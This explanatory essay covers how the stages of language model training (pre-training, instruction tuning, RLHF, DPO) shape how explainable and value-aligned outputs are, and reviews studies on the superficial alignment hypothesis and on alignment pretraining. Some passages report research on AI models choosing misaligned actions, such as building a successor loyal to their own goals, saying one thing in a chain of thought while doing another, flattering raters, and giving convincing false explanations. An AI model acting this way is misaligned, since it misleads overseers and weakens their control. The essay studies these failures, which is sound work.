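# How instruction tuning and preference tuning change the transparency and value alignment of language model outputs

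## The three stages of training and what each one rewards

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train the models behind assistants such as ChatGPT in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a corpus that covers much of the public web. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests paired with the answers people want. Preference tuning follows, moving the model towards answers that people, or other models standing in for people, rank above the alternatives. A model that has only been through pre-training is called a base model, and everything developers do to it afterwards is called post-training. A tuned model has been through instruction tuning, with or without preference tuning.

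Developers tune models to make them useful and to bring their outputs closer to what people value, but tuning does not necessarily make those outputs easier to explain or check. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines explainability as the ability to present a model's behaviour in terms humans understand. The paper distinguishes explaining how a base model uses its pre-training to respond to a prompt from explaining how an assistant acquired its conversational behaviour. Either explanation should start with the quantity that each stage of training optimises.

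### Pre-training and instruction tuning

*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which OpenAI published in January 2022, shows two completions of the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, a base model, continued with more requests for explanations to a 6 year old: gravity, then relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 by instruction tuning and preference tuning, began "People went to the moon". GPT-3's reply is a reasonable solution to the pre-training task, even though it looks like a failure of understanding. On a web page, a line like the prompt probably sits in a list of exercises, and the most likely next line is another exercise.

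The pre-training objective, in the notation of Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, treats the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that product:

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. If the model gave probability 0.5 to the actual next token, the loss at that position is 0.69. If it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The loss depends only on this probability, so training rewards truth and decency only so far as they make text more predictable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes.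 We would like a model to know about the misconception, but we do not want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers.

Instruction tuning keeps the loss and changes the data. A person (or, increasingly, another model) writes a good answer to the moon-landing request, and the developer computes the next-token loss on the tokens of the answer only, with the request $x$ as given context:

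$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The subscript stands for supervised fine-tuning, the other common name for this stage. Each step makes the next token of the written answer $y$ slightly more probable, given the request and the preceding part of the answer. After training on enough such pairs, the model follows a request with an answer instead of another request. The amount of data has grown considerably. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Tülu 3, an openly documented 2024 recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million examples, most of them generated by stronger models.

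This stage rewards the model for imitating demonstrations token by token. An equally good explanation of the moon landing in different words gets no credit, and the data contain no examples of what to avoid. The loss can also be a poor guide to how readers judge the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations for 16 passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations started to worsen after the first pass, but further passes kept improving human ratings, so they used a model of human preferences instead of the loss to choose which version to keep.

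### Preference tuning

Ranking answers is often easier than writing them, and a ranking gives information about bad answers as well as good ones. Lambert again uses the moon-landing request as an example. One completion in his comparison opens with the Apollo program and its successful landing in 1969, which is accurate but written for an adult. A labeller judging the answers for a six-year-old would presumably rank a plainer reply higher.

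To turn rankings into something a computer can optimise, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

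Equal rewards mean a coin toss. A difference of 1 means that labellers choose the better reply 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to output scores that make the recorded choices probable. If $y_w$ is the reply that won a comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost, the loss for that comparison is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

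For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies to each of some 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Any two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. In a side experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose rankings they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of a held-out group with 70%. The reward is therefore a fairly good prediction of judgments on which labellers themselves often disagree. Those judgments also depend on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models.

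The last step adjusts the language model so that its replies score well. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives the whole reply $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model at the start of this step, normally the instruction-tuned one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

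The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's own replies, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$; it is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model favours replies that it used to find unlikely. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is only accurate on text like the text it learned from, and without a penalty the model may collapse onto a single high-scoring reply. (InstructGPT had a further term, which kept up the likelihood of pre-training text so as to limit losses of capability elsewhere.)

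This problem has an exact solution, which researchers knew before 2023 and which Rafailov and colleagues put to new use:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. The best model's probability for each reply is therefore the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

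Suppose the instruction-tuned model has only three possible replies to the moon-landing request: a paragraph of dates and spacecraft parts, a shorter paragraph for adults, and a couple of sentences that a child could follow. In this invented example, their starting probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
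|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and parts | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Short, for adults | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| For a child | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. They give weights of 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the fourth column. Halving β squares the multipliers, which raises the child's version from a slight majority of replies to four in five. At β = 1, a model that always gave the child's version would get the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.61, for a net score of 0.39. That is lower than the 0.70 the starting model scores without any training, while the optimum scores 1.03.

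The formula also shows how much the result depends on the starting model. If that model gives a reply zero probability, no finite reward can raise it. At β = 1, a reply with a starting probability of one in a million would need a reward advantage of about 14 to become as likely as all other replies combined. This fits the common claim that tuning adds little knowledge, though real training only approximates the optimum, and the formula doesn't show how far a long or repeated run can move the model from its starting point.

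Finding the optimum by reinforcement learning is laborious. The developer has to train a reward model, sample fresh replies from the language model, score them and update, over and over. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in May 2023, does away with the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

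The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for every reply to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so it cancels. That leaves a loss that involves nothing but the language model, the starting model and the recorded comparisons:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

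Here $s(y)$ is how much training has changed the log-probability of a reply. In the example, at β = 1, the three replies have $s(y)$ values of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are exactly one unit apart, like the rewards 0, 1 and 2 that produced them. The tuned model's probabilities therefore encode its reward function. Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

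In experiments on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as RLHF or better. Widely used models trained with DPO followed in the autumn of that year, after developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. In theory, DPO and RLHF reach the same optimum, but this depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption holding and on training getting there. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while RLHF scores new replies as the model changes. Lambert judges that methods based on reinforcement learning still come out ahead, despite the extra work.

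For some tasks, a program can check the answer: a maths problem has a known result, and code passes its tests or fails them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses that check in place of the reward model. Tülu 3 applied it to roughly 10,000 prompts as a finishing step. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, made it the centre of its training recipe. Lambert puts the compute used for this at 147,000 GPU hours, against 2.8 million for pre-training the base model. Models tuned in this way typically write out a long chain of thought, meaning the reasoning that comes before the answer. The check usually looks only at the final answer or at whether the code runs, so two chains of thought that end in the same right answer get the same credit, however different their reasoning. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the developer keeps the KL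 penalty, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $\exp(1/\beta)$ and leaves the relative probabilities of all correct replies unchanged.

### What the objectives leave out

A user might ask the tuned model why its account of the moon landing left out the dates. Pre-training rewarded the kind of reason people tend to give in writing. If the instruction data contained such a question, instruction tuning rewarded matching the reason written by a labeller, who could not see the network's computation. Preference tuning rewarded reasons that labellers liked when they read them, and a checkable reward gave no credit for reasons. None of these objectives rewards an explanation for being true of the model, because none compares the explanation with the process that produced the answer.

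Ouyang and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to evaluate honesty. They wrote that measuring it would require comparing the model's output with its "belief" about the correct output, and that nobody can infer the beliefs of a large black box. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements about the world were correct.

Tuning may still produce true explanations as a by-product, for instance if raters happen to find them convincing. But if raters score a convincing false explanation one point above a dull true one, tuning at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the false one against the true one by 2.7.

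"Transparent" covers several properties, and the same training can improve some while worsening others. An explanation is plausible if a human reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect a specified property of the model's behaviour. Legibility is how easily a less capable reader can check whether an answer is correct. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Interpretability is the extent to which researchers can trace how the network computes its outputs. Introspection is a model's accurate reporting of its own internal states or behaviour that an outside observer could not infer from its text.

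### Isolating the effect of each stage

Comparing a base model with its own tuned version shows the effects of tuning better than comparing two companies' chatbots. The chatbots also differ in size, data and much else, so comparing them reveals little about tuning. Lambert gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base and to Tülu 3 405B, which is the same model after the Tülu 3 recipe. The base model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and what kind of year 2009 was. The tuned model names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. The size of the difference between two such models depends on the measure as well as on the training. A test that searches for the right name would score these two outputs as equal, but a person who wanted an answer would not.

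Comparing a pair of this kind doesn't show at which stage a property changed. Researchers can find out by measuring the property at each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at the end of a stage, but few developers publish these. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its Tülu and OLMo families. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) names OLMo 2 as one of the few projects to release data, code, training logs and checkpoints together. Tülu 3 goes through instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 (December 2025) keeps that order. R1-Zero provides a different kind of evidence, because DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without instruction tuning.

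Comparing checkpoints also has limits. Each stage introduces both new data and a new objective, so a change between two checkpoints could come from either. The stages run in a fixed order, so Tülu 3 shows the effect of DPO only on a model that has already learned from a million examples. For several 2026 models, including DeepSeek V4, developers trained many specialists, more than ten in DeepSeek V4's case, and then taught a single general model to match the relevant specialist's token probabilities on the general model's own outputs. It is hard to isolate the effect of a preference stage in such a model, and the leading closed laboratories do not publish the details of their training. Most stage-by-stage evidence therefore comes from open models with simpler training histories.

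The results of instruction tuning depend on the data used. Ouyang and colleagues tuned the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. Both models also did worse than a version of GPT-3 tuned only on about 13,000 prompts with human demonstrations, even though each had about a million training examples.

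The prompt is a more awkward confound. Researchers usually show a base model a few worked examples before the real question, since otherwise it may not answer at all, but they ask a tuned model the question directly. The two models then differ in both training and input, and either could cause a gap between them. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a good set of examples before the request. On the Bradley-Terry scale, those percentages correspond to reward gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9, so by this rough conversion a better prompt about halved the gap without any further training. The prompt was a strong one, chosen after two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prefix. The team kept the one whose outputs the reward model scored highest.

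Test questions can also bias the comparison. People who use a tuned model write their requests as instructions, which probably puts a base model at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues ran a second evaluation on requests that customers had originally sent to GPT-3. The results did not change much. Chat software can bias the comparison less obviously, because it wraps each request in a template with role markers and often a default line describing the model as a helpful assistant. A tuned model treats that line as a description of its role, but a base model that was not trained on the template may treat it as text to continue and begin its output by repeating it. The remedy is to run both models on both kinds of prompt, with and without examples and the template, and to attribute to training only the difference that remains when the input is the same.

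## What pre-training already supplies

As the formula for preference tuning showed, a tuned model's outputs depend heavily on what its starting model could already produce. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a strong version of this idea, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

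If this is right, a tuned model gives a particular date for the moon landing because of its pre-training text, and tuning explains little beyond the answer's tone, length and layout. Values are a harder case because it isn't clear whether refusing to help a burglar counts as a format.

Researchers have given three reasons for calling tuning superficial. Some point out that a few examples are enough to turn a base model into a usable assistant. Others point out that tuning needs to change very little of the network. LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small add-on matrices, typically adds less than 1% to the number of parameters. Still others get assistant-like answers from a base model with a well-chosen prompt and no further training. Each of these could be true without the others. A change that takes a million examples to learn might still fit into a small set of added parameters,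 and someone who had never seen a tuned model might find it very hard to come up with a prompt that works well.

### The evidence from 2023

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 more themselves, and added 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of five other models. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% with Google's Bard, and 43% with GPT-4.

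These percentages include ties, so GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time. The commercial models also had different base models, so a cleaner comparison is with a copy of the same LLaMA model that Zhou and colleagues tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. Raters tended to prefer LIMA's answers to that model's, despite its having 52 times as many examples. LIMA was less reliable at refusing. Only 13 of its training examples involved a toxic or malicious request. It responded safely to 80% of the 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with a malicious purpose.

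In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of tuning token by token. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and partial answer and recorded how it ranked the tuned model's token. On average, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. They called positions outside the top three shifted and reported that these made up 5–7% of the total across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, though the averages above imply 7.8%. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name, weight and length all fell at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens were mostly words like "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "sorry", and they became rarer as an answer went on.

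These counts need careful interpretation because the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had started. Given "Thank you for asking! The", it could finish the answer fluently, but without that opening it might have replied with another question. The count also gives every token equal weight. A "cannot" near the beginning can turn an answer into a refusal, and the two models' top tokens will probably match at most later positions because refusals usually continue that way. The count would then show little change from tuning, even though the answer had become a refusal. The tuned model's internal states may also differ at positions where the top token is the same.

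Even style and content are hard to separate. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, describe a base model that tended to answer maths questions directly and sometimes wrongly. When its answers began with "To find", it solved the problems step by step and got more of them right. *Nudging* (2024), which repeated the token comparison on models of up to 70 billion parameters, found that base and tuned models differ more often where the base model is uncertain. Tuning often seems to settle choices that pre-training left open, some of which affect whether the answer is correct.

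Lin and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could replace tuning. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, describes the assistant's role and gives three worked examples. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT scored safety. The averages were as follows.

| Base model | Plain template | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
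| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Safety improved the most. Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 with the plain template, 4.29 with URIAL, and 4.97 with URIAL using eight examples instead of three, against 5.00 for the tuned version. So a base model can produce considerate refusals with only a page of text as a prompt. But Lin and colleagues drew on tuned models to write that page, modelling the examples on the style of ChatGPT's answers and adapting the role description from Llama 2's chat version. They also wrote that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning. Their scores came from GPT models, which may give higher scores to answers that resemble their own.

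### Measuring how much tuning has to add

A thousand examples, a small adapter and a page of prompt are hard to compare. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on one scale by treating each as a computer program and measuring its length in bits. A task $T$, in their definition, is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for scoring outputs. The program $P$ can use the weights $\theta$ of a pre-trained model for free. The complexity of reaching a score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that gets there:

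$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Dropping $\theta$ gives $C(T_\delta)$, the complexity without the model. The difference between the two is the amount of information the model contains about the task. A program that solves 90% of grade-school word problems from scratch would have to handle English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. With a good language model, a few lines might be enough. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks are complex on their own but have short programs once a pre-trained model is available.

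Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and kept each one for which no other was both shorter and higher-scoring. Some programs contained a prompt with examples, some contained training examples and the code to tune the model on them, and others contained the weights of a LoRA adapter. They compressed the text in these programs with the model itself, using $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which the model assigned probability $p$. This is the pre-training loss in different units, so examples that the model already predicts well add almost nothing to the program's length.

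The experiments covered grade-school maths (the GSM8K benchmark), English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether replies obey rules such as "do not use commas". The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. Before adaptation, no model solved more than 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the larger Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. For translation, a 499-byte program raised the smaller Olmo 3's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4. Much of such a program is ordinary Python. The scripts for the prompt and data methods take 2,800 to 3,700 bits before any examples are added.

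Higher scores needed longer programs. The larger Olmo 3 reached 78.4% on maths with 151 kilobytes, and bigger programs hardly improved on that. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about 0.6 megabytes for its best maths score and about 3 megabytes for its best IFEval score. This counts slightly against the original slogan, because obeying formatting rules seems closer to "format" than arithmetic does, yet it took about five times as much information.

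Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared checkpoints. The best program they found solved 1.1% of the maths problems with a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B and 67.6% with the pre-trained version. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference, because the model was already close to its best. The contrast was greatest for SmolLM3, whose pre-trained version kept improving on maths until programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best scores, from 58.4% to 82.8% on maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. On this account, post-training mostly shortens the program needed to reach a performance that pre-training had already made possible, and also raises the best achievable score.

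Part of the collapse may come from the post-training data, which for both models included material for GSM8K and IFEval and so had already done some of the work that the short programs would otherwise do. The researchers also ran translation and a natural-language inference task to separate out this effect. Their appendix counts only the first stage of next-token training as pre-training, so the comparison also seems to include the later stages before post-training, which added 150 billion tokens for Olmo 3 7B.

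A short program may also be hard to find. The researchers counted the length of the finished adapter but not the 395,000 maths examples they used to train it. Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens. A bound on program length is therefore little help to a developer estimating how much effort alignment will take. It is more useful to someone worried that a few kilobytes could unlock a dangerous skill in an openly released model.

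### Gains that keep growing with more data

The main empirical objection came before the new definition. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples each of maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take two steps to answer. Scores followed a power law in the number of examples $D$, $P \propto D^{1/b}$. If $b = 4$, for instance, ten times the data would multiply the score by 1.8. The growth must eventually stop because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it showed no sign of levelling off after a few hundred examples.

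They then used GPT-4o to sort the mistakes that Llama 3 models made on maths and two-step questions. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as Zhou and colleagues would have predicted. Reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew, and the total number of mistakes closely tracked the number of reasoning errors.

Another test compared two copies of Llama 3 8B, one tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 maths examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems and the maths copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers side by side, using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the maths copy 0.24%. This weakens the 2023 evidence considerably, because both LIMA's headline results and URIAL's scores came from judges comparing or grading answers. Preference tuning trains on the same kind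 of judgments, so it may also reward wrong answers.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the target score is part of their definition. Some tasks may need little information to reach a fairly high score and a great deal to reach a very high one, so a curve that keeps rising is compatible with the hypothesis. The amounts are also small compared with pre-training data. Their entire maths training set comes to about 30 million bits, or under 4 megabytes, while Olmo 3 7B was pre-trained on nearly 24 terabytes of uncompressed text. All of the growth that Raghavendra and colleagues measured, from 100 examples to 10,000, probably came from no more than a few megabytes of data.

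This answers the point about saturation, but partly by weakening the claim. The 2023 version was that tuning teaches format. The new version is that adaptation needs little information, which can still include new reasoning. It also sets no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score, so it is hard to say which result would count against it. Chen and colleagues had proposed a stricter test, under which knowledge is superficial only if retraining the model's final layer is enough to bring it out, and maths failed that test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that final-layer training gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to limit "superficial" to what one layer can extract.

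Raghavendra and colleagues report another result that program length doesn't address. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. Then they taught the events to the base model and to a copy they had first tuned on two-step reasoning with older facts. On two-step questions about the news, the base model got 37% right and the reasoning copy 55%. When they put the event in the prompt instead, the base model got 34% and the reasoning copy 71%. The reasoning copy had already practised the experiment's answer format, which must account for some of the gap. Still, the reasoning tuning improved the model's use of facts that neither it nor pre-training had supplied, which seems to go beyond learning a format.

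### Whether values have to come late

None of these tasks measures values, or the stances on contested questions that instruction tuning may set. Developers usually add values after pre-training, but they can also do so during it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a reward model to score the pre-training text and trained models to predict each token given the score, so that a user can ask for high-scoring text. This method, conditional training, cut undesirable content by up to a factor of ten while keeping performance on other tasks. It also did much better than ordinary pre-training followed by tuning on the same kind of feedback.

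Conditional training was one of five objectives compared. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), reports that it generally did best, with two exceptions. A method that directly penalises bad text held up better against attempts to provoke toxic output, and filtering gave better results on a coding benchmark. Scoring the text added little to the computation needed for pre-training. Undesirable content included offensive comments, personal information and poor code, so the experiments showed that early training can affect whether a model produces such content. They were less informative about how a model would act if given power or a motive to deceive.

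Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model that learns to predict this text might behave like those systems. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the material about AI. One model had the ordinary mixture. For another, they removed most text about AI, using a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pre-training documents. The other two had the ordinary mixture plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI does the wrong thing in one model's synthetic documents and the right thing in the other's.

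They measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, the model has to design its successor, and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions drawn from articles. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and Tice and colleagues made no documents for them. Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

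| Text about AI in pre-training | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents, AI behaves badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents, AI behaves well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The bad examples had a smaller effect than the paper's phrase "self-fulfilling misalignment" might suggest, and they had no effect on the textbook questions. The textbook results are the better guide because the article documents covered the same situations as the test, although both sets of questions came from the same generator and probably share much of their phrasing.

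All four models then received the same post-training: instruction tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, and the model with good examples on 9%. About two-thirds of the gap between them remained, 25 points of the original 36. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress a behaviour more easily when the model has already learned to represent it.

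Good examples reduced the average score on seven capability benchmarks from 49% to 45% when they were included throughout pre-training, and to 47% when they were added only near the end. Tice and colleagues call this drop of 2 to 4 percentage points minimal, but some individual scores fell further. With examples throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Adding the examples only near the end left ARC Easy almost unchanged but lowered MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 53% to 47%. They trained each model only once, at about 20,000 GPU hours a run, so they can't tell how much of these changes is due to chance.

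Studies disagree on how early the examples need to come. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding examples only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well after post-training (15.2% misaligned choices) as adding them throughout (13.2%), and used about a tenth of the synthetic text. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a written constitution of values, into about 10% of the documents used to train 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. The comments appeared from the start of training for one model and only in mid-training, the final stage before post-training, for another. Both models trained on the same set of tokens and then had identical instruction tuning.

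Early comments changed which values the model favoured in moral dilemmas that its training hadn't covered. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while models with late comments or none favoured learning and creativity. The advantage of starting early, measured by the rate of risky choices, grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one. Late comments worked as well or better for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The disagreement with Tice and colleagues could come from the tests, since late training may be enough for situations close to the synthetic documents but too little to change broader priorities. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefits shrank when the post-training answers didn't match the character from pre-training, so the later stages still matter after an early start.

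Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) report the strongest grounds for scepticism in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and mid-trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. Then they tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and plain profit-seeking led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure dropped to 13%. Rules that appeared in the mid-training documents but not in the tuning examples carried over only weakly. The largest model followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents.

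These documents came late in training, so the result doesn't refute the case for including such documents from the first token. Nobody has tested that approach against contradictory tuning data in the same way. But the result fits the other findings fairly well. Pre-training can supply values as well as knowledge, and it seems to matter most where later training doesn't determine the model's behavior, though a small amount of tuning can override it where the two conflict.

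Training can also change a model's behavior without changing what the model says about itself. In conversation, the model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time described and endorsed it about equally. When Baines and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning instead of example answers, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its chain of thought and then made the profitable choice anyway.

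## What it means for outputs to fit human values

Researchers who report that a model has become more "value-aligned" can mean different things. Some mean that its outputs follow a developer's written rules. Others mean that the people who rate its outputs approve of them, or that it takes a particular stance on contested questions such as abortion. Still others mean that its outputs, taken together, match the spread of views or choices in a population.

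These meanings can conflict over a single question. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Suppose that 60% of a country's adults would answer no and 40% yes, and that a developer requires its model to set out the main arguments on political questions without taking a side. A model that always gives a balanced overview follows the developer's rule, and raters who like balance will approve. But it doesn't match the population, in which everyone takes a side, and it disappoints anyone who wanted it to defend immigration. Another model that says no in 60% of conversations and yes in the other 40% matches the population but breaks the developer's rule every time.

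Which meaning matters depends on how the model is used. A company that sells an assistant probably cares most about rules and approval. A social scientist testing a survey on simulated respondents needs the spread of views, including ones the company would rather its assistant didn't express.

### Rules and approval

The claim that tuning makes models more value-aligned is easiest to defend when alignment means approval, because preference tuning directly maximises predicted approval. Labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, and newer models show gains at least as large. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories by the base version of Olmo 3 7B with those by its fully tuned versions. The tuned versions won more than 97% of the comparisons, although the judge was a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. Raters may also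 reward flattery, a problem known as sycophancy.

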